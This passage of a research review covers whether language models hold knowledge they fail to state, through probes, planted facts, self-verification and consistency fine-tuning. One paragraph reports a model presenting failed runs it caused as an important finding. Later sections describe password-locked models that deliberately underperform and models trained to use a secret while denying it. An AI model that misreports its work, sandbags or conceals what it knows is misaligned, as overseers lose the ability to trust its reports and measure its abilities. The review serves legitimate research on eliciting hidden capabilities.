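Tao and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the prompt allowed the model to reply "unsure". When it did, they added its most probable informative token to the prompt and let the model complete the answer. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on DBpedia rose by between 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The larger Llama-3-70B gained more, rising from 11.2 to 23.0 per cent on popular subjects. So replying "unsure" does hide some right answers, but in the smaller model far fewer than the top-five scores imply. Even these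 gains probably include some lucky guesses, because the method forces the model to answer.

### Signs of error inside the network

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of error in models' internal activity. They had four models, all versions of Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. They marked each answer right or wrong, then trained probes to predict the marks from that activity.

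The strength of the probe's signal depended heavily on which part of the text was measured. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford" and weaker at the end, where earlier studies had usually measured it. The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on identifying whom a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

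| Source of the score | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's verdict on the answer (probability of "True") | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score of the least likely token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

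The probe at the answer was much better than the model's own verdict at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the probe at the end of the question scored 0.76 on trivia before the model had produced a word of its answer, so it must have picked up whether this was the kind of question the model usually gets right. Because the measure compares right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others, a probe that only detected easy questions would do well on it, even if the model did not know the answers to the questions it got wrong.

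Orgad and colleagues used a probe of the model's internal activity to choose among 30 answers the model had sampled for the same question. In some cases, the probe chose the right answer even though the model kept giving a wrong one. A probe trained on one kind of task also worked on similar tasks, such as another set of factual questions, but failed on tasks that needed a different skill. They interpret this as evidence that models encode truth in several separate ways, each tied to a skill. A probe's success on trivia is therefore weak evidence that a similar signal exists for arithmetic.

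### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers that a scoring method puts in the correct order. Both answers in a pair are to the same question, so a probe can't raise its score by detecting which questions are easy. The study used about 1,700 questions of four types: who wrote a book, who is married to a person, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. These questions have one clear answer and are hard to guess. For example, a spouse could be any of billions of people, whereas there are only about 200 capital cities.

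Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For every question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones. On 64 per cent of questions the model did not produce the reference answer, so they added it to the candidates. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family, then judged each candidate by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of these judgements by hand and estimated that more than 99 per cent were right. Searching for the exact wording of the reference answer would have missed most of the correct answers.

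They compared one internal score with three external ones: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked. The length adjustment takes the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. The internal score came from a linear probe, which multiplies each of the network's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct.

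The probe ranked answers better than every external score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. Its advantage over the best external score averaged 40 per cent, but ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. These are relative differences in the share of correctly ordered pairs, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 per cent. The average therefore doesn't mean that models leave 40 per cent of their knowledge unstated. The advantage varied so much between three models of similar size that the average is a poor guide to other models, especially much larger ones.

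One question from the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma's scores ranked six candidate answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
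| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the correct order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times in four. When asked to judge the candidates, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same very high score. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But it scored none of the six above one half, so a filter that accepted only answers rated more likely right than wrong would have rejected them all. The probe's perfect ranking therefore shows only that it separated the right answers from these particular wrong ones.

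The verdicts matter most for agreement training, because it teaches the model to match them. In every combination, asking the model whether an answer was correct ranked the candidates better than the probability of producing them did. This is direct evidence that a model can recognise facts it would be unlikely to state. Llama's gap was only 14 per cent because its verdicts already expressed much of what the probe could find. Agreement training may therefore have more usable information in a model like Llama, which has less hidden knowledge by this definition, than in one like Gemma, whose verdicts leave out more of the information.

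### Right answers that never turn up

On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the experimenters added the reference answer to the candidates for these questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate on 9 per cent of all questions, or about one in six of those where every sample was wrong. A random ordering would have done this far less often, because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1 across the study. Gekhman and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent, and 7.2 per cent of questions still passed.

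An answer with a probability of 0.3 per cent would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95 per cent of the time, so the missing answers probably have a lower probability. Even at 0.3 per cent, a training run that drew 64 samples per question would include the right answer only about one time in six.

These cases illustrate the coverage limit. If a method fine-tunes a model on its accepted samples, a perfect verifier would reject every sample for such a question and leave nothing to train on. Reinforcement learning could lower the probability of all the sampled wrong answers, but that probability would spread over the model's other possible answers without particularly favoring the right name.

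To reach these facts, a method has to get candidate answers from somewhere other than the model's samples, or rely on what the model learns from other questions. For instance, it could give the model a list of novelists and ask it to judge whether each one wrote a given book. The list would not be an outside label, because it would not mark the right novelist. But it would give the verifier many more wrong names that it might accept.

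In the same study, choosing among sampled answers improved accuracy only slightly. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly, averaged over the three models. Choosing the most frequent of the 1,000 samples gave 22.0 per cent, choosing the one with the highest probability gave 22.3, and choosing the one the probe scored highest gave 23.7. If the right answer was always among the candidates, the probe selected it 32.0 per cent of the time.

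However, missing candidates were not the main reason the probe did so poorly. The samples contained a right answer for 44.3 per cent of the questions, which is the score a perfect judge would have reached. The probe failed to pick a right answer on nearly half of those questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model produced many of the right answers by luck and had no information to confirm them. The probe's small gain fits the near-zero gains that Song and colleagues found when models filtered their own answers to factual questions.

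### What a probe's ranking shows

These measurements do not prove that the model knows the answers. The experimenters trained the probe on labelled examples, so the probe may have learned the answers from those examples instead of reading them from the model. It may also detect something that only correlates with correctness.

The probe is very unlikely to have learned the facts from its training questions. Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that appeared in the test. For marriages, they also removed training questions about people who were answers in the test, so that the probe could not learn that A married B and then recognise that B married A. Learning who wrote the books in the training set would not reveal who wrote those in the test. Halving the training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 hardly changed the results, which suggests that the probe learned a general sign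 of correctness rather than a list of names.

A subtler problem is that a probe can learn to recognise questions the model finds easy, as the probe at the end of the question did in the work of Orgad and colleagues. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this in training as well as in testing. They trained the probe almost entirely on questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question, which they obtained by making the sampling more random. Since both answers were to the same question, and the model probably knew the right one, the probe could not tell them apart by how easy the question was. They did not test whether the usual training method would have misled the probe.

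The probe could have learned to prefer whatever the model was likely to say, because the right answers in its training set were the model's most probable ones, while the wrong answers came from unusually random sampling. But a probe with that preference would rank answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom, so the preference can't explain why this probe ranked some of them at the top.

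Reference answers may also look different from sampled ones. They come from a curated database and are always complete, well-formed names, while a thousand random samples include many odd ones. A probe that scored well-formed names higher would favour the reference answer without detecting any knowledge of the fact. The Volvo example suggests this is not the full explanation, because "BMW Group" is as well formed as "Volvo Buses". A direct test would add the reference answer from another question of the same type, such as another book's author, to the candidates and measure how often the probe ranked it first.

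The comparison with the verdicts is also slightly uneven, because the probe learned from labelled answers to 2,000 questions, while the verdict came from a single prompt with no examples. Formally, hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, and the study tried three. Gekhman and colleagues had also asked the models to rate answers on numerical scales, but those ratings did much worse. A better way of asking might still bring out some of what only the probe could find, which would shrink the 40 per cent gap. That would benefit agreement training, because the model could use more of the information when judging answers.

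None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. A network might represent a connection between a writer and a book because their names often occur together, yet have no process that uses this connection to answer "Who is the author?" Gekhman and colleagues do not claim to have shown use. They also note that their definition of knowledge ignores related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. To show that a model uses the information, an experimenter has to change its internal activity and see whether the answer changes. Gekhman and colleagues mention earlier work in which such changes made models answer correctly where they had failed before, but those experiments did not concern the facts in this study.

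The sceptic's point therefore limits the conclusion but does not refute it. The network contains the information that separates right from wrong answers, since neither the probe nor its training data could have supplied it, and extraction requires at least that. Probing a model before such training cannot show whether training can connect this information to the model's answers.

### When judging is the weaker skill

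On some tasks, a model's verdicts on its own answers are a poor guide to whether those answers are right. In the pronoun task that Orgad and colleagues used, Mistral's verdicts scored 0.40, which means it tended to approve its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones. Training the model to agree with such verdicts would probably make it worse. In mathematics, the score of the least likely token in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer separated right from wrong answers well, at 0.89, while the verdicts it gave when asked about its answers scored only about 0.6.

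This seems to conflict with the finding that verdicts ranked facts better than answer probabilities did. The results differ partly because Orgad and colleagues compared answers across questions, where uncertainty is a useful sign of difficulty, while Gekhman and colleagues compared candidate answers to the same question. The tasks also differ. A model can judge a proposed author just by recognising the pairing of author and work, but to judge a mathematical answer in a single word, it has to redo the calculation without writing anything down.

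Researchers had earlier questioned the assumption that judging answers is easier than producing them. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models trained to imitate expert work can learn to produce it without the understanding a human expert would need. In their experiments with text and images, models could outperform people at producing answers but did worse than people on tests of understanding, such as choosing the right answer from several options. Because this compares models with people, it does not show that a given model judges less accurately than it generates. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-[In]Correct*, compared the two abilities within each model and found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing an initial answer.

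The models in those studies are now far behind the best available, but newer ones can misjudge their own work too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do as part of their jobs. In one test, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round, in which none of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, though that result concerns the quality of their work rather than their judgement of it.

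Models also tend to rate their own writing above that of other models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that real differences in quality may explain part of this preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more advanced ones were not less biased towards their own output, and could be more so.

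How much this harms agreement training depends on how the model favours its own work. If it adds the same bonus to the score of everything it wrote, the ranking stays the same when the method picks the best of the model's own answers, but more wrong answers get through when the method accepts all those above a fixed score. The harm is greater if the model favours text that resembles what it would usually write. Its most typical answers then get the largest bonus, and training on its verdicts strengthens its existing habits, right or wrong. A rare correct answer, such as "Volvo Buses" from a model that usually says "BMW", would be at the greatest disadvantage.

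## Experiments with knowledge deliberately planted in a model

A model that cannot name a town's mayor may have stored the name without being able to produce it, or may never have come across it. Outsiders usually cannot tell which, because most developers keep their training data secret and the published collections are too large for anyone to count reliably how often a fact appears. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model made-up facts. They then know which sentences the model learned from, and that it could not have learned the answers elsewhere. If the model later fails to state a fact, they can check whether it could do so earlier and whether it still recognises the answer.

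Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten different ways and fine-tuned eight models on the 1,500 sentences. They used a smaller model (3 to 4 billion weights) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

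The training sentences contained no questions. To test generation, the experimenters asked "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" To test verification, they proposed Hoibalbali as the answer and asked in one prompt whether it was correct and in another whether it was incorrect, so a model that always replied "True" would be right only half the time. They also asked about real drugs and diseases to check that the models had not started giving Hoibalbali as the cure for everything.

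### Learned first, forgotten last

In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For part of the training, their verdicts were well above chance while they could state almost none of the answers. With more passes through the sentences, both abilities levelled off and the gap between them shrank, although it never closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training sentences, could fall steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice when the model could recognise facts it couldn't state. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found something similar in small image generators, where changing a network's internal activity could make it draw a new combination of size and colour well before an ordinary prompt could.

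The design may have made verification look somewhat easier than it is. The wrong pairings that Davidson and colleagues describe joined the invented drug to a real disease, such as malaria, and the models handled these about as well before training as after it. They learned to accept the right pairing, which they could do merely because they had read the two strange names together. A wrong answer taken from another invented fact would have been a harder test. The training sentences also appeared in the user's part of the conversation, as did the proposed answers in the verification test, whereas generation required the model to write the name in its own reply.

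In the second phase, the experimenters trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts fell sharply. Their ability to verify the facts declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models and in those that had been trained on the facts for longer. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation failed, but it did not reflect the models' remaining ability to verify the facts.

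These models had stated the facts before, so their later failures cannot mean that they never learned them. Their verdicts show that some of the information survived as latent knowledge. Agreement training could help draw it out if the right names still appeared among the models' answers. Davidson and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers but not how often repeated sampling would have found the lost names.

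In the third phase, the experimenters replaced the original answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because the training sentences don't include the fact that the old answer has become wrong. Real news has the same defect, since an article about a new mayor seldom includes the fact that the previous one is no longer in office.

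A filter based on such verdicts would accept the old and new answers about equally often, so it could not move the model towards the new one.

These experiments all planted facts after pretraining, in short sentences that stated each fact outright. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that the effects would be at least as large with ordinary text, where facts are sparser and harder to pick out, but they have not tested this by training a model from scratch.

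### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Researchers outside OpenAI and Google can't control what those companies' models are trained on, so Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on facts that the web covers unevenly. From most to least covered, these were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of professional basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. To test verification, they gave the models either the true figure or a slightly altered one to check, such as a basketball score off by one to ten points.

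The results followed the same order as those for the planted facts. On the oldest and least covered events, the models could neither state nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it but not state it, and with still more they could do both. They reached this last stage earliest on share prices and never fully reached it on lottery numbers.

Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle stage. GPT 5.4, set to low reasoning effort, stated the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted correct scores 80 per cent of the time and rejected wrong ones 88 per cent of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model judges each person's score independently, it accepts only the right one in 70 per cent of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4 per cent (0.20 × 0.12). It accepts both in about 10 per cent and neither in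 about 18 per cent. Asking the model to judge both scores therefore settles the dispute more often than asking it to state the score.

Adjusting for chance narrows the gap between verification and generation. The model's verdicts were right 84 per cent of the time on average, but random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The verdicts therefore covered 68 per cent of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for generation, where random guessing scores close to zero.

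Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium did not close the gap. The table shows average percentages over the three kinds of fact, with low effort first and medium second. It omits the smallest OpenAI model, GPT 5.4 nano, which refused to answer most open questions about the less covered events.

| Model | States the right answer | Accepts a right answer | Rejects a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
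| GPT 5.4 | 45 → 45 | 82 → 90 | 64 → 61 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 → 31 | 71 → 91 | 54 → 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 → 64 | 82 → 86 | 83 → 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 → 62 | 89 → 90 | 75 → 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35 → 35 | 78 → 63 | 56 → 63 |

Generation hardly changed in any model. The OpenAI models became more likely to accept the answer proposed in the prompt, whether it was right or wrong, and the mini version rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers. Both companies have since released newer models, and these figures may not hold for them.

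The comparison was between low and medium reasoning effort, and did not include a model with reasoning switched off. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning switched off and on, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In models trained to reason, switching it on recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but could not state directly. A little reasoning may therefore provide most of the improvement in recall that reasoning can bring. The two studies also tested different kinds of fact. A model has many associations that might lead it to the name of a writer or a band, but little else in its memory leads to the score of one game in 2013.

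Some verdicts did not depend on memory. When the experimenters proposed a set of lottery numbers from 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that they were probably made up to test for hallucination, and judged them on that basis. In another case it reasoned that the numbers in such prompts are often correct. Such verdicts can be right without revealing anything about what the model has stored.

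Davidson and colleagues also tested for the multi-verse state using the American singles chart, which changes every week. They asked models whether a song had held a certain position in a given week, when it had actually held that position at least a week earlier or later. The models rejected these claims less often than claims about a random song from the top ten, and the effect was strongest for adjacent weeks. This resembles the result with updated facts, but the models may just have confused neighbouring dates, since nobody knows whether they learned the charts in order.

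### Candidates from a user and candidates from the model

Going by the basketball figures, a model could improve a great deal by filtering its own answers. If it gave the right score half the time, and accepted 80 per cent of its right scores but only 12 per cent of its wrong ones, then 87 per cent of the scores it accepted would be right. But when Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers to factual questions, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

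Davidson and colleagues think the difference arose because the facts in that benchmark had appeared so often in training that both abilities had reached their ceiling. But even the largest model in that test answered only 41.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so their explanation can be right only if nearly every fact had been either thoroughly learned or hardly learned at all.

The source of the candidate answers probably matters more. In the basketball test, the experimenters supplied the right score and made the wrong ones by shifting the points at random. A model that filters its own answers can select the right score only if it appears among its samples, and the wrong scores it has to reject are ones to which it assigns a high probability.

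Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing answers until a verifier accepted one. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from sudoku to general knowledge. Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from a verifier in a different family, and the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers when those came from themselves or a closely related model. The gains may be small partly because newer models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73 per cent of the DeepSeek models', against 1 or 2 per cent for older families.

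In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much more lenient models are towards their own errors than towards those of other models. They had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers from all six, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, they found that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. The models did not need to recognise their own writing for this to happen. When they answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they made the same or a compatible mistake 79 per cent of the time, so the misreading that produced the answer was still there when they judged it.

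If those odds held in the basketball example, a model that accepts 12 per cent of altered scores would accept between 24 and 54 per cent of its own wrong ones. After filtering, between 60 and 77 per cent of the accepted scores would be right, instead of 87 per cent. Even at 60 per cent, filtering would still raise accuracy by ten points, so the leniency alone is not enough to explain Song and colleagues' result. This is only a rough illustration, because medical scans differ from basketball scores.

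The rest of the explanation is probably that a model's answers to a factual question vary little, and filtering cannot correct a score that the model gets wrong every time. The methods also differed. Song and colleagues used the probability that older models assigned to a single word, while Davidson and colleagues had newer models reason before giving a verdict.

Davidson and colleagues showed that a model can recognise facts it fails to state, which is a condition for extraction. They did not test self-improvement, since they neither had a model choose among its own samples nor trained one on its own verdicts, so their experiments do not show that agreement training would make the model state those facts. Planted facts would suit a test of this, because the experimenter would know which answers the model had stored.

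### Abilities locked behind a password

A model can also fail at a task because it has learned to hide what it can do, which worries AI developers when they test for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that do this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming task, for example, a model with 7 billion weights wrote good code with the password and imitated the poor code of a model with 1 billion weights without it. They then tested whether training could recover the good answers without the password.

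Fine-tuning on a few good examples was usually enough to restore most of the hidden performance. When the task required a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, a single worked example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a whole solution. Training on some kinds of mathematics problem also restored performance on the rest, even when the experimenters had locked each kind with a different password.

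Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer and no examples. In one version, they sampled 640 solutions per round, fine-tuned the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the lost performance in programming but much less in mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that correct solutions rarely turned up. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when they had locked a model into producing random text. The ability was still in the network in every case, but reinforcement learning could recover it only if the model occasionally used it.

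Both methods relied on outside labels, either good examples or correctness checks. Agreement training would have to rely on the locked model's own verdicts, which the lock may well suppress too. The multiple-choice results show that training can suppress a model's ability to pick the right option as well as its ability to write a solution.

The abilities were probably easy to unlock partly because of how the experimenters hid them. Whether the models gave good answers depended only on whether the password was present, so one example could be enough to restore good answers across the whole task. The locking also trained the models to give good answers whenever the password was present, which may have left the ability unusually easy to bring out. To test whether a deeper lock would hold, the experimenters trained small networks from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to digits,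 with the password in place from the beginning. These networks needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked after their initial training, but the total was still small.

Isolated facts cannot all be brought out at once in this way. Showing a model how to write one correct program may bring out its ability to write others, but telling it who wrote one obscure novel does not tell it who wrote another.

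### Secrets that a model uses but denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted single pieces of information instead of whole abilities. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed a coded instruction, for instance to reply in exactly three sentences, but would not reveal it. The third gave advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, while claiming not to know the user's gender.

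They first checked that each model had learned its secret by setting tasks that required it. The trained models did far better than the originals and about as well as an untrained model given the secret in its prompt. This establishes that the trained models use the stored information and do not merely contain it, which the probing experiments of Gekhman and colleagues could not show.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The most effective method was to start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked, presumably because it had been trained to conceal the secret only in the assistant's replies. These methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the secret was the coded instruction or the user's gender. They mostly failed with the secret word, because training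 had strongly suppressed that word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

Methods that read the network's internal activity also helped the auditor, but less. One of them, the logit lens, shows which words the network would favour if it had to answer partway through its processing. Such methods worked best while the model was using its secret, for example to give a hint. When someone asks for the secret outright, the model can refuse without using it, so these methods may find little. A negative result from a probe therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, which may be in the weights but inactive while the model answers that question.

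In an earlier version of the experiment, the experimenters trained two of the models only on material about their secrets. This left traces throughout the networks' activity that made the secrets unrealistically easy to read. In the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training. Even so, a secret planted in one short round of fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that emerges over long and varied training.

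### Hidden, or hard to recall

A model trained to keep a secret can easily retrieve it but has learned not to say it. A model that fails to recall a fact has trouble getting from the question to the answer, not a learned tendency to withhold it. Starting its reply with "The author is" prevents a refusal but doesn't help it find the name.

Calderon and colleagues studied facts of the second kind. They counted a fact as stored if the model, with reasoning switched off, could complete it after reading the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. They chose facts that the passage should not give away. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet without reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about roughly 25 to 33 per cent. The models had the most trouble with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited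 pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it had stored, against 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

The direction of the question also mattered. If a passage says that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, models find it harder to answer which band played its first show there than where Oasis played its first show. In multiple-choice form, however, the reversed questions were no harder. As with the planted facts, the model can pick out an answer that it cannot produce.

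In both kinds of failure, a change of context can bring the answer out, but the verdicts differ. In the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, verification still worked after generation had failed, so the verdicts held information that the answers lacked. Cywiński and colleagues trained their models to deny the secret when asked directly, as in "Is the user a woman?" If the denial extends to such verdicts, agreement training would teach the model to keep its secret more consistently. Success in unlocking a password-locked or secret-keeping model is therefore weak evidence that agreement training can recover ordinary forgotten facts, and failure would not show that it can't.

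## Fine-tuning a model to agree with its own judgements

Li and colleagues, who reported that ChatGPT rejected its own correct sum, also tried to remove such contradictions through training. In their method, consistency fine-tuning, a model answers many questions and then judges each answer in a separate prompt. They discard the cases where the answer and verdict disagree, then fine-tune the model on both the answers and the verdicts from the rest. The trained model generates new answers and verdicts for the next round, but each round of fine-tuning starts from the original weights.

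A model that called every answer correct would always agree with itself, so all its answers would pass the filter. Li and colleagues prevent this by varying which verdict counts as agreement. For arithmetic, the model writes one correct and one incorrect answer, such as 80,167 and 98,815 for 89,541 − 9,374. It agrees with itself if it marks the first "True" or the second "False". For trivia, it writes a correct answer and a misleading one, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name, then picks the correct one after the two are put in random order. A verifier that ignores the answers therefore agrees only half the time. But if an answer and its verdict share an error, they still agree, and the pair is added to the training set.

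### More agreement, but not always better answers

The main experiments used Alpaca-30B, an early instruction-following model with 30 billion weights. Over six tasks, its average agreement with itself rose from 65.1 per cent to 85.9 after one round and 94.1 after three. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on all its answers and verdicts without filtering them, agreement did not improve (63.4 per cent), so the gain depended on the filter.

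The quality of the model's answers varied greatly between tasks. In the table, the scores for sums, planning and trivia are the share of answers that were correct. GPT-4 graded the answers for the other three tasks.

| Task | Before training | Trained without the filter | After round 1 | After round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing as a given persona | 0.418 | 0.404 | 0.777 | 0.837 |
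| Planning arithmetic | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.631 | 0.475 |
| Harmless replies to harmful questions | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| Sums | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.727 |
| Rewriting in a style | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.922 | 0.884 |
| Trivia | 0.663 | 0.684 | 0.671 | 0.675 |

The largest gain came on a task where the persona in the prompt can conflict with the request. The prompt might tell the model to be an advocate of gun control and then ask for a text on the benefits of the Second Amendment. The model is supposed to put the persona first. Alpaca could presumably write either kind of text, but it didn't reliably follow the persona. Its verdicts could help correct this, because it was right 82 per cent of the time when asked which of two personas had probably written a text. Training on texts that it attributed to the right persona made it write more of them. This is a useful improvement, but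 it looks like the training just made Alpaca more likely to write texts it could already produce.

In planning arithmetic, the model must change one number to bring a sum to a new total. Accuracy rose to 0.631 and then fell most of the way back, while agreement on the task climbed from 71 to 97 per cent. The model's verdicts in this task were about 97 per cent accurate before training and 96 per cent accurate afterwards. If it had judged its own answers that well, and had always produced a wrong answer when asked for one, agreement would have been about 71 per cent before training, as measured, but only about 72 per cent after the third round. Most of the extra agreement therefore probably came from wrong answers that the model approved. It may have approved them because it was asked to check whether the two sides of the equation were equal, but not whether exactly one number had changed,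 so an answer that broke the rules by changing two numbers could still pass.

On trivia, agreement between the model's answers and its verdicts rose from 79.9 to 96.4 per cent, but the answers hardly improved and ended slightly below those of the model trained without the filter. The filter did pick out better answers, since those that agreed with the verdict scored ten points higher than those that didn't. But such a filter mostly selects questions that the model already answers correctly, and training on those facts does little to bring out others. Li and colleagues suggest that the agreeing pairs reflect whichever ability is stronger, answering or judging, so only the weaker one improves. On trivia, the accuracy of the verdicts rose from 65.4 to 69.6 per cent.

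The method also helped less when the verifier was weaker. With Alpaca-7B, agreement between the model's answers and its verdicts on style rewriting rose from 61 to 82 per cent, but the quality of the rewriting fell from 0.612 to 0.598. The harmlessness of its replies still improved, from 0.733 to 0.796. Li and colleagues suspect that the small model's initial answers and verdicts were too poor for agreement between them to mean much.

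### Training answers to follow a ranking

Consistency fine-tuning compares a model's verdicts only with the answers it writes, not with the many less likely answers it could have written. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares how models generate and judge whole sets of candidate answers. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, answers yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after the words "A poodle is a kind of". The reverse happens with olives, where "fruit" is the most likely next word but the model answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

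To measure the mismatch, Rodriguez and colleagues turn both judgements into log-odds, which spread out probabilities near 0 and 1:

generator score = log( P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)) )

verifier score = log( P(Yes) / P(No) )

The generator score uses only the first token of the answer. The correlation between the two scores, computed over all candidates, is 100 per cent if they rise together along a straight line and zero if they have no linear relation. For category words such as "mammal", Gemma's correlation was 76 per cent, largely because both scores separate right words from wrong ones. The correlation was 55 per cent among right words alone, and only 19 per cent among right answers to trivia questions.

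RankAlign's main version trains the verdicts to follow the answers' probabilities, which can't improve the answers except by accident. The variant that matters for drawing out knowledge works in the opposite direction. It takes two question-answer pairs, and if the verifier is more confident in the first, it trains the generator to give the first answer a higher probability than the second. The loss for each comparison is

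loss = −log σ( β × [log P(a₁ | q₁) − log P(a₂ | q₂)] )

where a₁ is the answer the verifier prefers, β sets how sharply the loss reacts, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If β is 1 and the two answers are equally probable, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the difference in brackets is 3 and rises to 3.05 when it is −3, so training puts most effort into pairs in the wrong order.

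The two answers can belong to different questions. In Gemma's case, the verifier rates "mammal" as an answer about poodles higher than "fruit" as an answer about olives. Training would therefore make "mammal" more likely and "fruit" less likely, although both are correct.

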